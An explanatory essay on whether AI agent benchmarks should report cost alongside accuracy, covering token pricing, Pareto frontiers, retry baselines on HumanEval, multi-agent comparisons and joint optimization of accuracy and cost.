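# Should Agent Benchmarks Measure Cost Alongside Accuracy?

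## What does it mean to judge an AI agent by accuracy and cost together?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each task is solved. A task might be to fix a bug so that a project's tests pass, or to rebook a passenger within an airline's policy. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of tasks the agent solved. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University argued that an accuracy score means little without the cost of reaching it. Members of the group later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking that shows both accuracy and cost.

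### Agents, scaffolds and rollouts

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a scaffold (some developers say "harness"), which is the prompts, tools and control code that let it run a command, read the result and choose the next step. Kapoor and colleagues treat the difference between an agent and a plain model as one of degree. They count a system as more agentic the less supervision it needs and the more the model itself, rather than a fixed program, decides what happens next.

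A benchmark result reflects both the model and its scaffold, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains in its definitions. Changing the scaffold alone can change both accuracy and cost. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which collects evaluation results in a common format, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds on a benchmark called CocoaBench. The model solved 45.1% of the tasks in both Codex and OpenClaw, at about $0.70 each in Codex and $1.00 in OpenClaw. In Cocoa Agent, it solved 36.6% at $2.30 each.

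A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators average several rollouts per task, which multiplies the cost of the evaluation. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that even a single pass of one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model.

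### How the bill arises

Providers sell the use of a model by the token, a unit of text that in English comes to roughly three quarters of a word, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Input tokens are the text that goes into the model. Output tokens are the text it writes, and on most current price lists they cost about five times as much. Cached input is text that the provider processed a short while ago and kept, and reading it again costs a tenth of the normal input price or less. The charge for one call to the model is a simple sum, which OpenAI prints on its rate card for enterprise customers:

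charge = new input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

An agent's bill for a task is this sum added up over every call in the rollout. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold resends the whole history each time: the instructions, everything the model has written, and everything the tools have returned. Each call is therefore longer than the last, and if each step adds the same amount of text, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

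A hypothetical agent runs on GPT-6 Sol at OpenAI's listed prices. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens. The agent finishes after 30 calls.

| | Tokens over 30 calls | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 68,000 | $2.00 | $0.136 |
| Cached input | 1,102,000 | $0.20 | $0.220 |
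| Output | 15,000 | $10.00 | $0.150 |
| Total | 1,185,000 | | $0.506 |

The first call costs two and a half cents. The whole 30-call rollout costs about twenty times that with caching and about a hundred times that ($2.49) without it. With caching, 60 calls would cost $1.36, well over double the cost of 30, because the later calls process a longer history. Most of the cost of the 30-call rollout is for input, since the model writes only about 11,000 words.

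Real agents show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified and recorded every token. An average task consumed about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. When they broke down the costs for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work, although each cached token costs very little.

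The user is paying for test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while it works on a task rather than during training. Developers can increase it by letting the model reason longer before each step, allowing more steps, or running several attempts and picking one. More reasoning raises the number of tokens but not the price per token. The extra spending may not improve accuracy. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt every problem four times and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while in the most expensive runs the models viewed and edited the same files repeatedly much more often.

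A price list is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will cost, which has to be measured by running the agent. Token prices vary greatly between models. OpenAI alone charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. But the number of tokens used varies too. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks.

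Calculating an agent's cost takes care because cached tokens are priced differently from new ones. Anthropic, for example, charges 1.25 times the input price to write text into the cache for five minutes. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, therefore split the input into new tokens, cache reads and cache writes, each at its own price. Logs often include cached tokens in the input total, so an evaluator has to subtract them first to avoid counting them twice. Srinivasan and Menzies recomputed the costs on the Princeton leaderboard. In the worst case, a run listed at $489.29 came to $41.76, and its logs were consistent with this kind of double counting. Across 333 runs, however, the median published figure matched the recomputed one. Their totals cover only tokens and leave out hosting, paid tools such as web search, and the time of anyone who checks the work.

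The cost per task is the average of these bills across a benchmark, including the bills for failed attempts. Failures count because the user pays for them too, and they tend to be expensive. In Srinivasan and Menzies's data on software repair, tasks that fewer than 30% of the runs solved cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty.

### The Pareto frontier

Once each agent has two numbers, a ranking no longer follows automatically. Suppose a benchmark compares three invented agents.

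| Agent | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $1.00 |
| B | 78% | $0.10 |
| C | 75% | $0.50 |

B solves more tasks than C and costs a fifth as much, so nobody who cares only about accuracy and cost has a reason to pick C, even though it ranks third on a list sorted by accuracy. A is more accurate than B but B is cheaper, so neither is better on both measures. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent beats on accuracy or cost without being worse on the other. It includes A and B but not C.

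The choice between A and B depends on how much an unsolved task costs the user. Over 100 tasks, A solves 80 for $100 and B solves 78 for $10, so A's two extra solutions cost $90, or $45 each. A is therefore the better choice only for users who lose more than $45 on each unsolved task. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) turns this reasoning into a method by putting a price on each error. On a set of difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length before answering became the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.20. Dividing cost by accuracy gives $1.25 per solved task for A and $0.13 for B, but this ratio favours B for every user because it leaves out the cost of failure.

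*HealthAgentBench* (2026), a suite of 75 healthcare tasks, provides a real example much like the invented one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 38 tasks for $136, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 43 for $354. Both are on the frontier. The five additional solutions cost about $44 each, which may be trivial for a hospital but far too much for a student.

Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier more strictly because a user can mix two agents by sending some tasks to one and the rest to the other. Sending half the tasks to each of A and B would average 79% accuracy at $0.55. A fourth agent with 78.5% accuracy at $0.60 would then drop off the frontier, although neither A nor B alone beats it on both accuracy and cost.

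Unlike the invented scores, measured scores are inexact. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, a lead of two percentage points is one task. Srinivasan and Menzies calculate the smallest gap a benchmark can detect. Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks, their results differ on six, and the same agent wins all six. If the agents were equally good, the probability of such a one-sided split would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, just under the conventional 5% limit. With five differing results it would be 6%, which is not significant. So the smallest detectable gap on a benchmark of *n* tasks is 6/*n*, and separating A's 80% from B's 78% takes at least 300 tasks even in the most favourable case. Many agent benchmarks are much smaller. On the frontiers of seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next more expensive one were too small to be statistically significant. The agents may still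 differ in accuracy, but a buyer who moves up the frontier often pays more for a gain that may not be real.

### Reporting, controlling and optimizing

"Measure cost alongside accuracy" can mean three different things, and people often run them together.

The most modest demand is to report what each agent spent next to its score, preferably with token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost at other prices. The ranking can stay as it was, with A on top. Anyone defending this demand has to show that the figures are accurate enough, and stay useful long enough, to be worth collecting. Current practice often falls short of even this demand. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) cites an audit of papers on agent benchmarks, which found that many disclose too little about the cost of running the models and other details for outsiders to interpret the results independently.

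A cost-controlled evaluation goes further by including spending in the comparison itself. Evaluators can give every agent the same budget of tokens, turns, time or dollars. The developers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, capped each attempt at $4. Or evaluators can let spending differ and compare agents only at a stated cost, as the frontier does. Either way, a fair comparison also keeps the tasks, tool permissions and prices the same, as the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) explains. The choice of method can change the result. Under a cap of $0.50 a task, A would run out of money on many tasks and might well finish behind B. The case for control rests on the claim that uncontrolled comparisons mislead, for example because an agent can gain its lead from extra attempts rather than a better design, and even someone who doesn't mind the bill could accept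 that argument.

Joint optimization is a demand on the people who build agents to search for designs that raise accuracy and lower cost at the same time. They might try to reach A's 80% for $0.30 by shortening the prompts or by giving the easy steps to a cheaper model. The search is worthwhile if such designs exist and save more than they cost to find. Each of the three demands needs its own defence, because a company can do this privately without ever publishing a figure, and a researcher who wants to know the most that agents can do may insist on controlled comparisons without any interest in lowering cost.

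There are also three main objections. Prices change so fast that a dollar figure may soon be out of date. Safety tests need to measure a model's best performance at any price, so a spending limit could make a dangerous model look harmless. And rankings that favour cheap agents may hide what AI can do for someone willing to pay more.

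## Why should an agent benchmark count cost at all?

Anyone who pays for an agent cares about its price. Kapoor and colleagues argued that cost also matters to researchers who don't care about money, and their argument begins with the randomness of language models.

### How more attempts raise a score

An agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next because the model picks each token partly by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and there is a way to recognize a correct solution. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, or 65% for ten attempts and 99% for 44. The extra attempts raise the success rate without improving the model, and each one costs money.

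When nothing can check the answers, a developer can still ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Kapoor and colleagues cite studies in which such majority votes raised accuracy on mathematics problems, chess and general knowledge. The gains from voting soon level off, but accuracy can keep rising for much longer when each answer can be checked. Programming contest problems, for example, often come with test cases, so a developer can keep sampling programs until one passes. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for these contests, solved almost nothing on its first attempt, over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there is seemingly no limit to the amount of computation that can raise accuracy this way.

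If that is right, a ranking by accuracy alone rewards spending. Two developers could enter the same agent, one allowing it a single attempt per task and the other a hundred. The second entry would rank higher, and readers would take it for a better agent.

The claim that there is no limit holds only if the check never accepts a wrong answer. A few months later, three of the same researchers studied what happens when faulty code can pass the tests (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*). Suppose each attempt at a task has probability *p* of being correct and probability *q* of being wrong but still passing. If an agent retries until a solution passes, that solution will be correct with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), and allowing more retries can't raise this. With *p* at 30% and *q* at 5%, the limit is 86%.

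To measure the effect, Stroebl and colleagues let models retry against a small set of tests, then judged the results with a much larger set. Weaker models wrote more code that passed the first set and failed the second. Many of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each faulty solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

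A user therefore gains less from retrying than the AlphaCode figures suggest, but the problem for rankings remains. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the faulty solutions would have gone unnoticed if the same tests had been used both to decide when to retry and to score the results. On such a benchmark, an agent can keep raising its score by paying for more retries, even when the resulting code doesn't work.

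### The HumanEval experiment

Kapoor and colleagues used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, to test whether extra attempts explained published agents' scores. Each problem describes a function and, in the version they used, includes a few example tests that the agent can run. The agent's score depends on separate tests.

"AI Agents That Matter" tests three agents with high reported accuracy and public code. All three run the model's program against the example tests and start a more elaborate procedure if it fails. LDB follows the program's execution step by step to locate the bug. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions. The paper could not include AgentCoder, which topped the leaderboard, because its code was not public.

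For comparison, they ran the models alone and built three strategies that need only a few lines of code:

- Retry runs the same model again, up to five times in all, until its program passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, so that later attempts differ more from earlier ones.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and hands the problem to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

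They ran every agent five times in April 2024 and averaged the results. The table shows most of these results, with the cost of one pass through all 164 problems.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
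| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |

The most accurate of the elaborate agents, LDB with GPT-4, beat warming by a tenth of a percentage point, which is not a significant difference, and cost 2.6 times as much. Reflexion cost 59% more than warming and LATS cost 55 times as much as warming, yet both were less accurate than warming and slightly less accurate than GPT-4 alone. Among the cheap options, escalation beat LDB with GPT-3.5 by almost five points for less than half the money.

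Kapoor and colleagues write that Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, but their figures contain an exception. When GPT-4 wrote the code and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 debugged it, LDB cost a little less than warming and scored about two points lower. The pattern otherwise holds. With the June 2023 versions of the OpenAI models, warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, while LATS scored 83.5% for $360.

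### What the experiment supports

Kapoor and colleagues argue that buyers need cost figures, that rankings without them encourage waste, and that researchers can't identify good designs without considering cost. The experiment supports some of these conclusions much more strongly than others.

A buyer comparing accuracy alone would find LATS and GPT-4 without any scaffold about equally good, but LATS costs 70 times as much, at about 82 cents per problem compared with just over one cent. A programmer who wants one function would not notice the difference, but a company that runs an agent millions of times would. None of the papers that introduced the three agents gave cost as a headline figure, so a buyer could not learn this without repeating the work.

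There is much less evidence about incentives. Kapoor and colleagues warn that without cost control, researchers will build "extremely costly agents just to claim they topped the leaderboard". Their experiment shows that extra spending can raise a score, since four more attempts per problem lifted GPT-4 from 89.6% to 93.2%, but it doesn't show that developers were spending more to gain rank. LATS cost by far the most and finished below the plain model, at least in the rerun. Kapoor's team assembled the high-scoring version of LDB, with GPT-4 as the debugger, themselves, and LDB's own developers had never reported that combination. The warning is a reasonable prediction given that retrying raises scores, but testing it would take evidence of how developers behave when a leaderboard ignores cost.

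The conclusion about research is the one that Kapoor and colleagues say holds "even if we ultimately don't care about cost". When a new agent beats a plain model, two things have changed, the design and the amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams of agents with single ones, separates them with an identity:

agent − single attempt = (agent − best simple method at the same spending) + (best simple method at the same spending − single attempt)

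The first bracket is the gain from the agent's design, and the second is the gain anyone could have gotten by spending the same amount on the same model. LDB with GPT-4 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-4 alone. Warming gained 3.6 points for less money, so the second bracket accounts for at least 3.6 of LDB's 3.7 points, and LDB's design accounts for at most 0.1.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared a new agent with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval. Many researchers had therefore credited planning, reflection and debugging with gains that a loop of repeated attempts could match. This finding is serious regardless of anyone's budget. But the experiment can't show that the elaborate designs are worthless. By Srinivasan and Menzies's rule, a single pass through HumanEval's 164 problems can't detect a gap smaller than 3.7 points, and repeating the same problems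 five times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the model's randomness. LDB could have a real advantage of a point or two that the benchmark is too small to detect.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this reasoning into a rule for reading such comparisons. If a simple method costs less and does at least as well, the agent's design has produced no gain. An agent shows a gain only if it beats a simple method that cost at least as much. By this rule, the averages show no gain for Reflexion or LATS over simple retrying. Whether LDB with GPT-4 shows a gain is unknown, because nobody ran a simple strategy that cost $6.36.

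For this part of the argument, a benchmark could count tokens or attempts instead of dollars. Kapoor and colleagues prefer measures of computation to prices for model evaluation, where researchers want to know which model or method is better. But the argument does depend on a particular view of what benchmarks are for. Kapoor and colleagues call retrying "scientifically meaningless", which is fair if the aim is to find better designs. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do may regard success on the hundredth attempt as a real finding.

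### How far HumanEval can carry the argument

The experiment used models that are now more than two years old on a benchmark that was already easy for them. GPT-4 alone failed only about 17 of the 164 problems, so a better agent design could not raise the score much. The problems were also ideal for retrying, because each came with example tests. An agent fixing a bug in a large project or booking a journey often gets no such feedback until it has finished.

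Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning, reflection and debugging might well help on harder tasks such as the software issues in SWE-bench. The first version of their paper had a heading about a lack of evidence that these methods were responsible for the gains. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they changed the heading to say only that the source of the gains is unclear, and they added a counterexample. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, outperforms GPT-4o with retry and reflection even after adjusting for the computation each uses. Deliberate reasoning can therefore help more than the same amount of computation used for retries, at least when a developer has trained the model to do it.

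Later results on SWE-bench Verified support the concession. *EvoMAS* (2026) presents a system that evolves designs for teams of agents. To rule out the possibility that its gains came from using more tokens, the paper also reports results for simpler agents made to use the same token budget. With one model, SWE-agent solved 33.6% of the tasks on 2.3 million tokens. Restarted until it had used 29 million, it still solved 33.6%. Ten separate runs, with a language model choosing the best result, used 40 million tokens and solved only 37.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, EvoMAS still led by 7.7 points at a matched budget.

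The developers ran these tests on their own system, but the results contradict the argument from HumanEval in two ways. Retrying barely helped, and a more complex design did better at equal cost. The case for controlling cost is just as strong, because the developers needed a cost-controlled comparison to show that their design was responsible for the improvement.

### Do researchers still mistake spending for design?

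Much of the research since 2024 is about teams of agents, in which several copies of a model divide up a task or discuss it. A team makes many more model calls than a single agent, so it raises the same question as LATS.

Debate is a simple case. Several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi discusses 2025 results from Choi and colleagues, who used five copies and two rounds and averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote among the five answers given before any discussion was right 74.7% of the time. Voting among five answers raised accuracy by nearly eight points over a single answer, and the discussion then lowered it by about three.

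The vote was also much cheaper. A debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

single answers, where *r* is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The second term arises because, from the second round on, every agent also has to read what the others wrote. If the question and the answer are equally long, *r* is one half, and two rounds among five agents cost as much as 20 single answers. The vote needed five.

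Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline that pooled several independent answers. In 53 of them, the team had no lead over the pooled answers. Only 15 of those 53 teams had clearly beaten the single answer by more than chance, so noise contributed as well as the weak baseline. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so 53 in 123 is a poor estimate of how often such leads disappear in the wider literature. The count does show that it was still easy to credit a team with an advantage that disappears against a stronger baseline.

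In theory, a team of agents should struggle to beat a single agent that costs the same to run. If every agent receives the same prompt, a message from one to another can't add any information about the answer that the prompt lacked, and it may leave some out. Tran and Kiela (2026) develop this argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* and test it on questions that require combining several facts. When single agents and teams had the same number of tokens to think with, single agents matched or beat the teams in three families of models. The theory alone isn't conclusive, because a real model often does better when it thinks more about the same information. Discussion is one way to do that, though the tests suggest it is seldom the best.

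Giving agents separate roles may not help either. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) built a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on one small 7-billion-parameter model. They gave the team and a single agent the same number of model calls for improving their prompts, then tested both on 134 household tasks in a simulated text world. The team solved two more tasks than the single agent, a difference well within chance, and made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The planner and the critic might have helped more with a larger model.

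The problem also appears beyond teams, in systems that have a language model write programs and then improve them over many generations. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared such systems with simpler methods. One simple method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully and asked for new ones. With a budget of $20 per problem, it matched or beat the more elaborate ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems that involved finding better mathematical bounds. It also beat a specialized system in six of ten machine learning competitions, with 24 hours for each.

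Gideoni and colleagues also studied automated searches for better agent scaffolds, a setup close to the original experiment. Each search tried dozens of designs on one year's questions from a mathematics competition and picked the winner. On the next year's questions, every winning design did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had tested each design on so few questions that the winners were largely lucky. When the researchers retested the most promising designs on more questions before choosing, a simple random search found one that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

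They suggest two reasons why others had missed this. Papers often present a new method together with an impressive discovery, and readers take the discovery as proof that the method is good. Researchers also tend to copy a rival method's published score instead of rerunning it under the same conditions. Equal budgets alone would not make such a comparison fair, because prompts can also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles in a square in three out of three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one out of three without them.

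Readers can seldom correct for unequal spending. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. The two reports had used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading they still could not tell whether the scores were comparable. In their audit, none of eight well-known papers introducing agent benchmarks disclosed the cost of running the models in any form. Without that information, they say, nobody can tell whether a score came from one pass or from the best of a thousand. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a milder form of the problem. Developers often plot their own system's accuracy against its budget, then compare it with rivals that ran on a different,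 usually unstated budget.

The audit is weaker evidence of recent habits than its date suggests. One person did the scoring, and most of the eight papers came out before Kapoor and colleagues published theirs. Practice had already begun to change by then. Kapoor and colleagues noted in *New paper: AI agents that matter* (2024), the blog post announcing their paper, that plots of accuracy against cost had become increasingly common in the two months since they first released the HumanEval results.

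Even careful scaffold comparisons can involve small differences. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) cites results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where changing the scaffold moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 2.8. On HumanEval, four extra attempts raised GPT-4's score by 3.6 points. The benchmarks differ, but the effects are close enough in size that a few unreported retries could be mistaken for a better scaffold or hide a worse one.

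Some comparisons at equal cost do favour the more complex design. Teams can do better when their members hold different information, when an outside tool can check their work, or when they run on different models that make different mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model different parts of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. Debate found the right candidate 18% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote that used almost as many tokens. But a random guess would have been right 25% of the time, and a single call that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Debate beat voting at similar cost but was still useless for this task, because the team's members rarely passed on everything they knew.

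*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains for teams. It compares single agents and teams under the same limit on total steps. Every kind of team did better than the single agent on a financial analysis benchmark, by 57% to 81% in relative terms, but worse on SWE-bench Verified, by 2% to 15%. The value of a design therefore depends on the task, and no general rule in favour of simple agents could have predicted both results.

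It is less certain how much of the gain in finance came from the design. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues set the same limit for single agents and teams, but the teams used far more of it. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, while teams with a central coordinator took 27.7. The later experiments instead cap the combined number of tokens that a team's members write. The cap excludes input because a single agent in the pilot read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a cap on total tokens would mostly have penalized teams for rereading the same prompts.

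## Can an agent be designed for high accuracy and low cost at once?

Joint optimization is a search for agent designs that combine high accuracy with low cost, whereas cost-controlled comparisons only evaluate existing agents. Kapoor and colleagues tried joint optimization on a small question-answering system, and other groups have since searched much larger sets of designs.

### A problem with two goals

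A design covers everything the developer can choose: the models, the prompts, the number of steps and so on. Let *D* be the set of possible designs, *a*(*d*) the accuracy of design *d* and *c*(*d*) its cost per task. The problem is to

maximize *a*(*d*) and minimize *c*(*d*) over all *d* in *D*

Usually no single design does both. The solution is the set of undominated designs:

{*d* in *D* : no *d′* in *D* has *a*(*d′*) ≥ *a*(*d*) and *c*(*d′*) ≤ *c*(*d*), with at least one of the two strict}

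This is the Pareto frontier again, drawn through designs that someone could build rather than agents already on a leaderboard.

To choose one design from the frontier, a developer needs a further rule. One is to set a minimum accuracy *a*₀ and look for the cheapest design that reaches it:

minimize *c*(*d*) subject to *a*(*d*) ≥ *a*₀

If ties in cost go to the more accurate design, each value of *a*₀ that some design can reach gives a point on the frontier, and raising *a*₀ step by step gives every point. The two forms therefore have the same solutions. *SCOPE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second form for systems that process data in several steps. It starts from a system that uses an expensive model for every step and accepts a loss of at most 1% of that system's accuracy.

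Another common rule is to maximize a weighted score, *a*(*d*) − *λc*(*d*), where *λ* is the accuracy the developer would give up to save a dollar. This rule can miss part of the frontier. Suppose design X solves 70% of tasks at $0.10 each, Y solves 73% at $0.50 and Z solves 80% at $0.90. All three are on the frontier. Y scores higher than X only if *λ* is below 7.5 percentage points per dollar, and higher than Z only if *λ* is above 17.5, so no weight selects Y. The omission rarely matters, because sending 70% of the tasks to X and 30% to Z would also solve 73%, for $0.34 per task. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model for Which Role?*, tested the rule on eight sets of real designs. They measured each frontier by its hypervolume, which for two goals is the area of all the combinations of accuracy and cost that some design on the frontier matches or beats. Varying the weight recovered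 over 99.9% of that area in all eight sets.

The harder problem is that a developer must run a design *d* on many tasks to learn its accuracy *a*(*d*) and cost *c*(*d*). Searching for a good design therefore has a fixed cost *F*, which the developer pays once. If the chosen design then costs *v* per task, the total cost after *n* tasks is *F* + *nv*. Joint optimization increases *F* to reduce *v*.

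### The HotPotQA experiment

Kapoor and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Their system wrote a search query, retrieved two passages, wrote a second query based on them, retrieved two more and then answered. They built it with DSPy, a framework that automatically improves a system's prompts.

DSPy's basic method runs the system on training questions, records the runs that succeed and puts up to eight of them into the prompt as worked examples. The examples raise accuracy, but the user pays for them at every call. A second DSPy method, random search, tries 16 sets of examples and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

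For joint optimization, Kapoor and colleagues used Optuna, a general tool for searching over settings. It also tried 16 designs, varying four things:

- the temperature of each step, from 0 to 0.6
- the number of examples, up to eight
- which examples to include
- whether to add instructions on formatting the output

The researchers had 100 training questions, and used 50 to collect candidate examples and 50 to compare 16 designs. Optuna searched for designs with high accuracy and few tokens in the examples and instructions. It returned each design unless another was at least as good on both measures and better on one. From the returned designs, the researchers chose the one with the highest accuracy on the 50 comparison questions. This was also the highest accuracy among all 16 designs, so the final choice ignored cost except to break ties. The saving came from the search, which could use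 fewer than eight examples and penalized longer ones.

They then ran every design five times on 200 new questions, with GPT-3.5 and with Llama-3-70B.

| Model and design | Accuracy | Cost per 100 questions | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 43.6% | $0.095 | none |
| GPT-3.5, formatting instructions only | 37.7% | $0.071 | none |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy examples | 47.0% | $0.384 | $0.03 |
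| GPT-3.5, DSPy random search | 49.5% | $0.376 | $2.70 |
| GPT-3.5, joint optimization | 50.9% | $0.174 | $2.71 |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 44.8% | $0.194 | none |
| Llama-3-70B, formatting instructions only | 52.7% | $0.111 | none |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy examples | 62.2% | $0.661 | $0.03 |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy random search | 61.7% | $0.643 | $4.82 |
| Llama-3-70B, joint optimization | 60.1% | $0.374 | $3.84 |

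Joint optimization cut the cost per question by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B, compared with the cheaper of the two DSPy methods. The test could not distinguish the designs by accuracy. The jointly optimized Llama design scored 2.1 points below the best one, but by the rule of 6/*n*, 200 questions can't detect a gap smaller than three points.

Kapoor and colleagues report that the search pays for itself after about 1,350 questions. Dividing the extra cost of the search by the saving per question gives 1,275 questions for GPT-3.5 (roughly $2.69 divided by $0.0021) and 1,332 for Llama-3-70B. These figures compare joint optimization with DSPy's basic method, which involves hardly any search. Random search is a closer comparison because it also tried 16 designs. It cost two cents less than joint optimization with GPT-3.5, a difference recovered after nine questions, and a dollar more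 with Llama. A developer already searching for accuracy can therefore search for low cost too at almost no extra expense, which is a stronger result than the one in the paper's summary.

The experiment is limited, though. Every design made the same two searches in the same order, so the optimizer could shorten the prompts but not add or drop steps. A system whose steps are set by a fixed program is hardly an agent on Kapoor and colleagues' own scale. They also scored retrieval rather than answers, counting a question as solved if the system had found all the listed passages. And 50 questions are very few for choosing among 16 designs. A design with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64% on a sample that small, so the winner may have won by luck. The error bars don't reflect this uncertainty, because they cover only repeated runs of the finished designs.

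The table also shows, though the paper does not dwell on it, that Llama-3-70B with only formatting instructions was slightly more accurate than the jointly optimized GPT-3.5 design and cost 36% less. An optimizer that searches over examples but can't change the model may therefore miss the largest saving available.

### Searching over models and structures

Later searches could change the model, and some could also change the structure. *syftr* (Conway, Dey and colleagues, 2025), built at DataRobot, searches for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The developer of such a system must choose a model, a way to split the documents, a retrieval method and much else, which makes about 10²³ possible combinations. Some are simple pipelines, and others are agents that plan their own searches or criticize their own answers. One agent type is LATS, the tree search that did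 badly on HumanEval.

syftr sorts the designs it has tried into better and worse ones, then proposes new designs that resemble the better group. It also saves money by giving up early. As results come in, it works out the highest accuracy and lowest cost that are still plausible for a design, and stops testing if even that combination would fall below the current frontier.

On five question sets, syftr found designs that were on average about nine times cheaper than the most accurate ones and kept most of their accuracy. Compared with the default settings of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building these systems, it found designs that were 37% cheaper at equal accuracy or 6% more accurate at equal cost. Simple pipelines appeared on the frontier far more often than agents, but this is only weak evidence against agents because the optimizer spent more of its trials on the cheap pipelines once they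 started to do well.

Every frontier flattened out at the expensive end, where a small gain in accuracy often multiplied the cost by ten or a hundred. Conway and colleagues also replaced the small models in frontier designs for a set of music questions with larger models from the same companies. Accuracy rose by 17.3% on average and cost rose 67-fold. Joint optimization can remove waste, but developers still have to trade accuracy against cost.

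A search also doesn't reveal the true frontier, because a better search can still find better designs. *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026) replaces the statistical optimizer with a language model that reasons about which design to try next, and compares this approach with the method that syftr uses. On an exam that the system itself generated from healthcare documents, the best design from syftr's method scored 71.5% at $1.28 per thousand questions. The language model found one design that matched that score at $0.29 and another that scored 77% at $0.74.

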